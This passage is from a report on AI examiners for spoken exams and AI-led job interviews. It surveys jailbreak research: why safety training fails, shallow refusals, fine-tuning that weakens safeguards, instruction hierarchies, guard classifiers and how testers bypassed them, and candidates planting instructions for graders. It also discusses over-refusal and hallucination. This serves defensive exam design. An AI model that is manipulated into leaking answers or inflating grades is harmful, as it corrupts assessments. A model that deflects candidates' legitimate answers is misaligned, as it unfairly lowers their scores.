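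The model also cited invented page numbers, although it had received plain text without any. In an exam about authorship, a genuine author who can't remember making a point on page 10 may hesitate, and the hesitation could count against her. Church and colleagues want such exams to be supervised, with a human examiner reading the transcript and making the final judgement. They also warn that students could hide instructions to the model in their submitted work.

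### AI-led job interviews

Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, with a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Of the 70,884 applications the firm received between March and June 2025, 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI called Anna, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

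Anna introduced itself as an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics, from commuting to career goals. Applicants then took a standardized test of language and reasoning. Human recruiters made every hiring decision after reviewing the interview and the test results.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% got a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a recruiter. The extra offers don't seem to have gone to unsuitable people. Of all applicants assigned to the AI, 5.42% were still in the job after a month, compared with 4.62% in the recruiter group. Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), a later version of the paper, adds that people hired from the AI group were no less productive.

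Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain to more consistent interviewing. The AI covered at least ten topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. Scoring may also have contributed. Recruiters scored their own interviews in one group and the AI's in the other, and they gave the AI's slightly higher scores. They also relied less on the interview and more on the language test when the AI had conducted the interview.

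One group received more job offers than the other, even though random assignment had made the two equally able on average. If an exam board gave some candidates in a speaking test an AI examiner and others a human, their marks could differ in the same way. The board would have to show that marks from both kinds of examiner meant the same thing.

Many interviews also went wrong, which the average doesn't show. Jabarian and Henkel had a language model sort the available transcripts by how each interview went. The AI system failed in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue with an AI. Ordinary telephone problems affected about a tenth of interviews in both groups. The firm could still benefit overall, because the offer rates count everyone assigned to the AI, including those whose interviews failed. An exam can't offset some candidates' failed sessions with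 better results for others. If 7% of 100,000 candidates lost their session to a crash, 7,000 would need another.

When applicants were offered a choice, 78% of those who chose picked the AI, perhaps because it could interview them immediately. Those who picked the AI scored somewhat lower on the later tests than those who picked a recruiter. In a survey, applicants rated the two kinds of interview as about equally stressful but found the AI less natural. About 3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a person. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, so its results may not represent all applicants. The New York students were more negative about stress, but they were comparing the AI with a written exam, not another interview.

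Other applicants don't turn up. In *Better Together* (2025), another hiring experiment, only 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants invited to an AI interview completed it. The interviews took 30 to 40 minutes, so many people may have objected to the length rather than the AI.

The Philippine interviews partly resemble a speaking test because they followed a common guide, recruiters judged the applicants' English, and a job depended on the result. But much of the conversation concerned facts such as location and working hours, which have no secret answers that an interviewer could reveal. The firm also only needed to know whether an applicant was good enough, while an exam often has to separate candidates of similar ability. And an employer that wrongly loses a good applicant can hire someone else if others are waiting, but a candidate who needs a visa may have no good alternative.

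*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job. The firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there.

### Why there are few known incidents

The universities' reports contain no confirmed case of a student manipulating the examiner. Ipeirotis and Rizakos describe no such attempt, and Bar-Ilan's system for flagging planted instructions was never triggered. The reports also contain no confirmed case of a student failing because of the AI, although the faults in New York clearly disrupted many conversations.

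This is weak evidence that the exams are secure. If 1% of students had a trick that worked, there would be about a 48% chance that a group of 73 included no such student. Bar-Ilan examined more people, but its result depends on how sensitive the flag was. If the flag caught only one attempt in ten and there were 20 attempts, it would have a 12% chance of missing them all. Two of the models also read students' programs, where students could have planted instructions.

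Successful manipulation is also unlikely to become known, because those who benefit have no reason to report it and staff may never read the transcript. In New York's spring exams, the audit rule selected one exam for human review. At Illinois, Challen and Zilles found the inflated grades described in the previous section only because they later audited the transcripts. A university that discovers a successful trick has no general duty to publish it, and publishing the details could help others use it.

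Students in an unsupervised exam may also have easier ways to cheat than manipulating the AI examiner. Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that a second AI could feed a student answers through a headset, and that neither the transcript nor the video would reveal it if the student repeated them naturally. Tighter supervision would prevent this, but could make manipulating the examiner more attractive.

### After a failed session

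The remedy for a failed session depends on what went wrong. If the examiner asked sensible questions but the grader misjudged the answers, someone can mark the transcript again. Bar-Ilan designed its grading so that an appeals committee could follow the calculation step by step. If speech recognition garbled an answer, the reviewer has to listen to the audio. If the examiner cut a student off or spent ten minutes on a misunderstanding, the student needs a new session to give the answers they didn't get to give.

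The New York students could start again after a failed attempt, and the system graded their best one. In spring, the examiner's voice ran for about 39 minutes per student, while the average graded exam lasted 30, because the total included aborted attempts, connection tests and other ungraded sessions. Bar-Ilan's system could end an exam if a student showed signs of distress, and let students complain if it showed them code that wasn't theirs, but nobody needed either procedure.

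Counting the best attempt helps students whose connection failed, but it also rewards anyone who tries again. Suppose a student takes an exam twice without learning anything in between, and luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, her better score will on average exceed her true level by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. If σ is 2 points out of 20, she gains more than a point on average. In a high-stakes test, examiners would therefore need to let everyone retake it on the same terms, or reserve free resits for faults they can verify and count only the new result.

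Job applicants have fewer remedies when an AI interview fails. At the Philippine firm, they could apply again, and 8% of applicants submitted more than one application during the experiment. Recruiters also had a recording of each AI interview, so they could have noticed that a call had crashed through no fault of the applicant, but an applicant who did not reapply depended on them to notice.

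## Safety training and filters against jailbreaks

An exam provider that lets a model talk freely with candidates has two general defences against manipulation. The model's developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, and separate filters can check its inputs and outputs. Companies built both defences mainly to stop chatbots from helping with weapons and crime, so the published success rates don't directly apply to exams.

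### How models learn to refuse

After its original training, a language model has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests and keep to its instructions. It usually begins with demonstrations, which are requests paired with good replies, including harmful requests paired with refusals. The developer adjusts the model to make those replies more probable. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired about 10,000 harmful requests with refusals written by GPT-4o. Two small open models trained on these pairs complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test.

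Preference training usually follows. People, or another model, compare pairs of replies to the same request, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred replies. A common method gives each reply a score r and sets the probability that reply A beats reply B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). This is the simple formula from item response theory, with two replies in place of a candidate and a question. If raters prefer a polite refusal over instructions for a burglary, the refusal scores higher and the model learns to produce similar replies.

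In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers also train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, and an attacker can write a request for which these goals outweigh safety. The second is mismatched generalization. Safety training uses less varied text than the original training, so a model can understand many kinds of input that it never learned to refuse.

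Wei and colleagues designed attacks around these two ideas and tested them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of the time. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 from the companies' own safety testing. Those models are now obsolete, but researchers still use both ideas to explain jailbreaks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on one of them, mismatched generalization, and argues that attacks a model resists individually may work when combined, because safety training didn't cover the combination.

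Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models wouldn't solve the problem, because the conflict between goals comes from the training itself and a more capable model understands more kinds of input that safety training may have missed. Later evidence fits this argument. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, that differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. A provider therefore can't assume that the most capable model will be the hardest to manipulate.

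### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at what safety training changes inside a reply. They compared safety-trained models with their original versions at each position in a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the trained model gives the next word w a probability p(w) and the original gives it q(w), the divergence is

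Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

summed over all possible words. It is zero when the two models agree. Qi and colleagues found that it was large for the first few words and much smaller afterwards, so the training had mainly changed how the models began.

The opening words of a model's reply strongly affected whether the rest was harmful. The original version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests in a standard test. Making its replies open with an apology and a refusal reduced this to 2.1%. When a safety-trained model's reply already had a harmful opening, the chance of a harmful continuation rose from near zero to over 50% as that opening got longer.

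Both stages of training encourage this shortcut. People who write demonstrations don't write replies that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In preference training, the model is scored on its own replies. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, it is rarely penalized for what it would write after it had started to help. If the same is true of exam rules, a model acting as examiner that starts to explain an answer will probably finish.

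Qi and colleagues made models more robust by adding training examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. Its method has the model assess the request and reach a decision before answering. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signals distinguish harmful replies more clearly as they get longer, so a reply can be checked again partway through.

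### When a test provider adapts a model

A provider might want to fine-tune a model on transcripts of good examiners so that it asks shorter questions and sounds less like an assistant, but even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 ordinary examples of following instructions, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its score on a broad knowledge test also fell from 69% to 55%. They describe the loss of general ability as mild, but it would matter to an exam provider.

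The damaged model could apparently still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Guo and colleagues restored 96.9% of the safe version's preference for refusing by copying its last layer's internal state at the start of the reply into the damaged version. Retraining on a few safety examples also worked. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough.

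Prevention worked less well. LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small set of added parameters, kept the rate at 2.4% after 100 examples, but the rate reached 44.8% after 5,000. Choosing the ordinary examples that conflicted least with safety training still left the rate above 50%. Screening the data for harmful content doesn't solve this either, because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, damaging samples can look harmless.

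Guo and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models. Even so, mixing refusals into the training data and repeating security tests after every adaptation is a sensible precaution that takes a provider little effort. The quick recovery may not extend to exam rules, though, because the ten examples restored a behavior the model already had, and most models have never learned to withhold a correct answer from someone who asks for it.

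### Exam rules are not safety rules

General safety training makes an AI examiner unlikely to explain how to make a poison, but a candidate who wants a better result will ask for the answer, a hint or a higher grade. "What would a good answer have included?" is an innocent question almost anywhere else, and developers train models to answer it helpfully. In an exam, only the provider's instructions forbid it. This is a case of what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, with only a few sentences of instructions to counter extensive training in helpfulness.

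Protection is uneven even among requests that developers consider harmful. According to Davies, testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow category of biological misuse that companies had invested in preventing, but only about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A provider who reads that a model withstood hours of expert attack should check what the experts were asking for. Hardly any developer will have spent comparable effort on stopping a model from confirming that an answer is right.

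### Ranking the provider's instructions above the candidate's

Training a model to rank instructions by their source comes closest to the defence an exam needs. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares ordinary language models to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights, and proposes that models follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. The developer's system instructions rank highest, followed by the user's requests and then by text from elsewhere, such as web pages and documents.

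In an exam, the provider's rules are the system instructions and the candidate is the user. Ranking system instructions above user messages helps if a candidate tells the examiner to abandon its role, because that directly contradicts a rule. But the examiner can't ignore every request, since a candidate may reasonably want a question repeated, so the provider has to specify which requests to grant. If the rules don't mention examples, asking for an example of a good answer doesn't contradict them, and the ranking doesn't help.

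Models also follow the ranking imperfectly. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) finds that a model can give too much weight to the user's request even when the system instructions forbid it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) adds that models learn to rely on the label attached to a piece of text, which makes labelling errors dangerous. For example, if a provider's software pastes a candidate's earlier answers into the system instructions to remind the examiner of them, her words carry the provider's authority. A hidden evaluator could cause the same problem by quoting her in its guidance to the interlocutor.

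A model that only grades the finished transcript is easier to protect, because it should not obey anything the candidate said. The software can label the candidate's answers as outside text, which has the lowest authority, and instruct the grader to treat everything in them as material to be marked. This should reduce the risk that the grader obeys a planted instruction to award full marks.

Candidates can also influence a grader without giving it an order. *HEV Generative Sandbox* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Raina, Liusie and Gales showing that certain phrases can sway models that judge text, regardless of the text around them. If such a phrase contains no instruction, ranking instructions by priority may not stop it. In a spoken exam, speech recognition would also have to transcribe the phrase correctly, but in a typed answer or submitted essay it would reach the grader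 unchanged. One check is to grade a suspicious transcript again with the odd passage removed. A large drop in the mark would justify having a person read the transcript, since the passage might also contain a good answer.

### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those that break a rule. Its developer can train it for that task alone because it doesn't have to converse with anyone. The best-documented guards come from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

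Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two classifiers using a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list permitted explaining school chemistry and forbade acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers had a model without safety training write requests and replies of both kinds, then used software to produce more versions by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. They trained the classifiers on these and on ordinary harmless conversations. One classifier checks the user's message. The other repeatedly estimates, as the model writes its reply, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and stops the reply if the estimate gets too high.

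The researchers then offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break a prototype. About 183 people spent an estimated total of over 3,000 hours trying. No submission got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic from Claude's users, which made it unusable as a product.

A later version was more practical to run, refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and requiring 23.7% more computation. In an automated test with questions about chemical weapons, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%. However, nobody spent 3,000 hours attacking this version, so the most impressive security result and the low refusal rate come from different systems.

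Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could disguise a forbidden exchange so that neither the question nor the reply looked harmful alone. Their new classifier therefore evaluates the reply together with the conversation. This took more computation, so they added a less demanding first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of signals that the protected model already computes while writing its reply, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

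| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then full classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then full classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

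The cost saving is clear, but the security gain is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, they would have expected 3.7, but would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one. Experts outside the reward programme also found jailbreaks that worked across the forbidden questions for the third system in the table, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

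An exam provider could write its own constitution, which might permit the examiner to repeat a question but forbid it to use terms from the reference answer, comment on whether an answer was right, or promise a grade. The boundary would be much finer than the one between school chemistry and weapons. For example, the examiner could fairly ask "Do they communicate by text?" if the candidate had already mentioned text, but otherwise the question would give away part of the answer. The guard would need the whole conversation and the marking criteria to tell the difference, and the provider would need many labelled exam conversations to train it.

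In a spoken exam, the candidate may already have heard a hint if the examiner starts speaking before the classifier has finished checking the reply. Sharma and colleagues had a related problem in their prototype, where a software fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or word fragments) after the classifier had flagged a reply. An exam system could hold back each sentence until it passes the check, though this would lengthen the pause before the examiner speaks.

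The outsiders who attacked the prototype did best by exploiting the automated grader that scored their attempts. They rephrased forbidden questions into nearly harmless ones, or obtained very long replies that happened to touch on many points in the marking scheme. A candidate could copy the second tactic without a jailbreak by reciting everything she knows that is vaguely related to the question. A rubric that only counts key ideas would reward her, so it should also assess relevance.

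### How hard current models are to jailbreak

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models. The testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works on most forbidden requests) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to jailbreak.

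The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also finds that the best safeguards are improving. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, though the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. Attacks have also improved, and in February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

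Results like these can become outdated quickly. According to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic says an updated classifier blocks that exploit in over 99% of cases, but this is weak evidence that it would block new ones.

A single candidate is unlikely to spend $14,000 on an attack, but a tutor with 100 customers could recover that sum by charging $140 each, provided the method kept working. The $14,000 estimate is also for some of the best-protected requests in the industry. Getting an examiner to give a hint, or planting an instruction that changes a grade, could cost much less.

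### Models that hear the candidate's voice

Someone attacking a speech-to-speech model can use tone as well as words. *AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine audio models with 300 spoken jailbreak attempts, set in companies, banks and healthcare. The five commercial models, from Google and OpenAI, resisted almost all of them, with average defence scores of about 99 out of 100. In the company setting, three of the four open models scored between 68 and 76, and the fourth, Ultravox, scored 97.

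The open models may be less secure than their scores suggest. Li and colleagues warn that these models often failed to recognise the audio, which can inflate their scores because a model can't carry out a request it hasn't understood. An AI examiner that mishears candidates would look secure for the same reason. The researchers also report that a speaker's emotion affected the models' defences, which matters when a candidate is upset. They used GPT-4o to judge the responses. They created the attacks with speech synthesis, so the test doesn't show how models would react to the hesitant speech of a real language learner.

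Li and colleagues also had models make recruitment, admissions and loan decisions from short recordings. The models generally favoured speakers who sounded calm, fluent and American. Grading from a transcript hides the speaker's accent, although transcription errors may still disadvantage the speaker. Grading directly from audio avoids those errors, but the voice itself can affect the result. The size of the bias varied widely between models. On a scale where zero means equal treatment, GPT-4o Audio scored 0.07 in the decision tasks, while the average for all nine models was 0.63.

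A cloned voice can also deceive the examiner about who is speaking. In another of their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 89.5% of cloned voices as the person they imitated, while GPT-4o mini Audio accepted 14%. Stricter instructions reduced the error for all models. Exams taken at home should still check identity another way, because even 14% is far too high when a visa depends on the result.

### Candidates who speak of war, illness or drugs

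Over-refusal means refusing or deflecting a legitimate input because it resembles a forbidden one. It annoys ordinary chatbot users, who can rephrase, but in an exam it can lower a candidate's score. For example, the examiner might ask a candidate to describe a difficult decision, and she might explain how her family fled a bombardment. If the examiner replies that it can't discuss violence and changes the subject, she loses the chance to develop her best answer. She may also conclude that she has said something wrong and keep her remaining answers short.

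A filter with a low overall refusal rate can still disadvantage some candidates, because refusals cluster by subject. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' false alarms increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. If one answer in a hundred were about war, and a filter wrongly blocked only those answers, an overall error rate of 0.05% would mean that it blocked 5% of them. The candidates affected would include refugees, as well as nurses and pharmacists whose daily work involves drugs and disease. Their lower scores would be construct-irrelevant variance, because they would reflect the candidates' life histories rather than the ability being tested.

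An examiner can also deflect without refusing. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model play users in emotionally and ethically difficult conversations with popular chatbots. The chatbots generally stayed polite and safe but often became repetitive, shallow or moralizing, and more so as the emotional tension rose. The simulated users were deliberately provocative and tended to justify bad behaviour, so a candidate who calmly describes an illness might get a better response. But if the examiner offers stock sympathy and then changes the topic, she has little to respond to, and someone reading the transcript might not notice anything wrong.

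Avoiding sensitive questions helps only a little, since candidates bring up these subjects themselves. An examiner that can only choose from reviewed questions can't improvise a lecture, but a filter on the candidate's words could still divert the conversation. An exam provider could instead apply topic filters mainly to what the examiner says, and let candidates talk about anything that answers the question. The provider would need a separate procedure for candidates who seem to be in danger, with a person who can step in and a new test if the conversation has to stop.

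Before launch, providers can measure the problem by recording legitimate answers about war, illness, crime and drugs, pairing each with an equally good answer on a harmless subject, and comparing the follow-up questions. They should repeat this test whenever they tighten the security settings. Anthropic's prototype had a 44% refusal rate because its designers put security first. When Sharma and colleagues applied their later methods to the same forbidden subjects, the rate fell to about 1.74%.

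### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate depends on who judges the attacks and which attacks the testers try. The choice of attacks made a large difference in Sharma and colleagues' results. Without the classifiers, 86% of attacks on safety-trained versions of Claude succeeded in one test and about 14% in another.

The test with the lower rate reused attempts from the prize competition, where people had often altered the questions until they were mostly harmless. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of these attempts. The test with the higher rate used only attacks that worked on such a model. The two rates therefore don't show that one version of Claude was six times as secure as the other.

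The comparison group can mislead in a similar way. Liu and colleagues report that adversarial users raised the overall risk of harmful output 4.3 times over the baseline. But the baseline users talked to the model with every filter on, so the figure may reflect weaker protection as well as hostile users.

Models used to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded also make errors. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that high jailbreak success rates didn't match how much dangerous knowledge the models had, and that the judges tended to base their verdicts on toxic-sounding language. Such a judge would miss most failures in an exam, where the damaging reply is a friendly one that contains the answer. *GradShield* (2026) notes that seemingly minor choices in an evaluation can change measured safety considerably.

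For an exam, the most useful measure of a jailbreak is its effect on the score. A developer could add an attempted manipulation to transcripts of ordinary performances and count how many grades rise. This tests only attacks on the grader. Testing attacks on the interlocutor requires live conversations and a judge who checks whether the interlocutor told the candidate something that then earned her credit. A public collection of jailbreaks about weapons would be little use for this, because it wouldn't include a request as ordinary as "Am I on the right track?"

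## Detecting hallucinations during a live exam

A guard model that looks for forbidden content would miss most hallucinations, because a false statement can be polite and contain nothing forbidden. Catching them requires a separate check for false statements. In a spoken exam, that check has to finish within about a second, before the pause disrupts the conversation.

### Three kinds of error

An AI examiner can make a false statement about the world, such as dating Turing's test to 1936 instead of 1950. It can contradict the exam's own material, for example by giving the wrong revenue for a company in a case study. It can also contradict what was said earlier in the conversation, including by attributing to the candidate something she never said, like the hospital job in the first section.

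Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, argue that it is unhelpful to group errors with different causes under one name. For an exam provider, the source needed to check a claim also matters. Software needs an outside source to check a claim about Turing, but it can compare a reply directly with the case study and the conversation so far, because the provider already has both texts.

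A language test mostly asks about the candidate's own life and opinions, so the most damaging errors are probably those about earlier turns. They are easy to miss because they often appear in questions. For example, "How do you fit your studies around your hospital job?" makes a false claim if the candidate has no hospital job. *MultiChallenge Update*, by Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran, describes a benchmark that tests two of the skills an examiner needs to avoid such errors: using details from earlier turns and staying consistent with its own statements.

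### Why models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

They trace such errors partly to a model's original training, in which it learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Correct spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. To avoid generating false statements, a model would in effect have to tell true ones from false ones. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by turning the model into a classifier, which accepts a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. They test this classifier on a mixture of half true and half false statements and show that, roughly,

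share of false statements the model generates ≥ 2 × share of statements the classifier gets wrong

The full version subtracts two corrections, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are realistic on average. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026) also calls it well established that models fabricate more about rarer subjects.

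Later training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting uncertainty. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore does better by guessing. Preference training can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

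Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right answer earns one. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns an average of p − (1 − p)t / (1 − t) points, which is positive only if p is greater than t.

An exam provider can't change how companies train their models, but it can limit what a model examiner needs to know. People usually ask a chatbot for facts, whereas a candidate is there to supply them, so an examiner that is unsure of something can ask the candidate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know". A bank of reviewed questions gives an examiner much the same protection.

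Language models may be more likely to hallucinate about obscure real subjects than about invented ones. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked models about little-known artworks and research papers, and about others that didn't exist. The models declined to answer more often when the subject was invented. Fan and colleagues suspect that a little knowledge makes a model more likely to guess. If so, testing an AI examiner on an invented topic, like Challen and Zilles's Korvath Procedure, could underestimate how often it would hallucinate on a specialised real one.

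### Losing the thread

Conversation adds another source of error. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting the instructions for tasks, such as writing a short program or solving a maths problem, over several messages. A simulated user revealed at most one new detail per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the models got the full instructions at once. When the researchers put the same fragments into a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording of the instructions explains little of the drop.

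The models mainly became less consistent. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared a good run (the 90th percentile of scores) with a bad one (the 10th percentile). According to the version Laban and colleagues published in 2026, good runs got about 15% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to an average of about 50 points out of 100. In an exam, a model could therefore follow one candidate well and another badly, even if both gave the same answers.

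The models often filled gaps with assumptions, proposed a complete answer too early, and kept relying on it after new details contradicted it. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns. An examining model that did the same might assume early on that an applicant studies medicine and interpret everything else she says on that basis, or overlook a point she made halfway through.

Reminding the model of earlier details recovered only part of the lost performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 points with full instructions and 59.1 when the instructions arrived in pieces. Repeating all the earlier details at every turn raised the lower score to 65.3, while a single recap at the end raised it to 76.6. This is another reason to base grades on a fresh reading of the finished transcript. Even with as little randomness as possible in GPT-4o's replies, good and bad runs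 still differed by about 30 points.

Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, finds that GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, though follow-up questions may also be harder. *MIRAGE* (2026) is more encouraging. It tested whether models could still use evidence from earlier in a conversation as the conversation's state changed. GPT-5 succeeded in all three states on 76 of 100 questions, while the open models were less stable.

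These tasks differ from exams, where an examiner usually has to ask a sensible question rather than produce a finished program. The hidden evaluator's job is closer to these tasks, because it forms a judgement from answers that arrive in pieces. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to a mismatch between what users mean and what models assume, and report a method that reduces it considerably. Laban and colleagues never told their models that details would arrive gradually, but an exam provider can, and can also instruct the model not to fill in missing details itself.

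### Hallucination rates and grounding

Published hallucination rates range from about 1% to over 60%, mostly because researchers ask different questions. Fan and colleagues asked models difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming, and had another model ask two follow-ups. For every subject except programming, the hallucination rate was the share of checked claims that lacked support. Across the four subjects, the rate averaged 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on. They also cite a rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family on well-documented topics.

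*HalluWorld* (2026), which compares models' statements with a defined reference world, includes newer models. On its hardest settings, which the researchers selected because many models did badly on them, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 17.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 17.8%, both with reasoning. An examiner that asks short questions makes far fewer claims than a model writing a referenced legal answer, so none of these figures predicts the examiner's error rate. A provider would have to measure that on its own exams.

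Fan and colleagues found that when models had to cite sources, errors became more common in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the false references from the first turn reappeared later, apparently because the models built on their own mistakes. In programming conversations, errors became less common in later turns because the questions became narrower. An examiner that keeps to one well-defined topic might also make fewer errors.

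Reasoning before answering can also reduce hallucinations, but it takes time. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning and 28.8% with a little, although more reasoning didn't always lower it further. A provider that turns reasoning off to shorten the pauses in a spoken exam may therefore get more false statements.

Grounding means giving the model a text and requiring it to base its reply on that text. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's overall hallucination rate fell to 30.2% and GPT-5.2's to 38.2%. Search reduced invented sources much more than invented details. On research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, but in 29.5% of cases the source still didn't support the claim.

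This problem is easier in an exam because the case study is short, people have checked it, and it fits in the model's instructions, so there is no search step that could fail. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, describes a similar approach in which the model answers from a pre-approved set of sources and can more safely decline when they contain no evidence. But giving a model a reliable source doesn't stop it from losing track of a conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that looking up relevant documents improved answers, but models still did worse on average when the question arrived in pieces, whichever search method they used.

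Grounding also conflicts with preventing answer leakage, because the reference answer is the best source for checking what an examiner says about the subject. A separate checker could have access to that answer, as Challen and Zilles's evaluator does, as long as the checker only blocks replies and doesn't suggest new wording.

### Asking the model ten times

Semantic entropy detects some hallucinations by testing whether a model keeps giving the same answer. Suppose an examiner is about to tell a candidate when Turing proposed his test. The software puts the question to the model ten times, and another model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1950" and "Turing proposed it in 1950" count as one. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

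H = −Σ p ln p

summed over all groups. If nine answers give 1950 and one gives 1936, H is 0.33 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. If five give 1950, three give 1936 and two give 1948, H is 1.03. It would be zero if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. With a cut-off of 0.8, the software would let the first case through and stop the second.

Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version of the method worked about as well as the standard version, which weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. They tested the standard version on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.698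 for asking the model whether its answer was true and 0.691 for measuring variation in wording rather than meaning.

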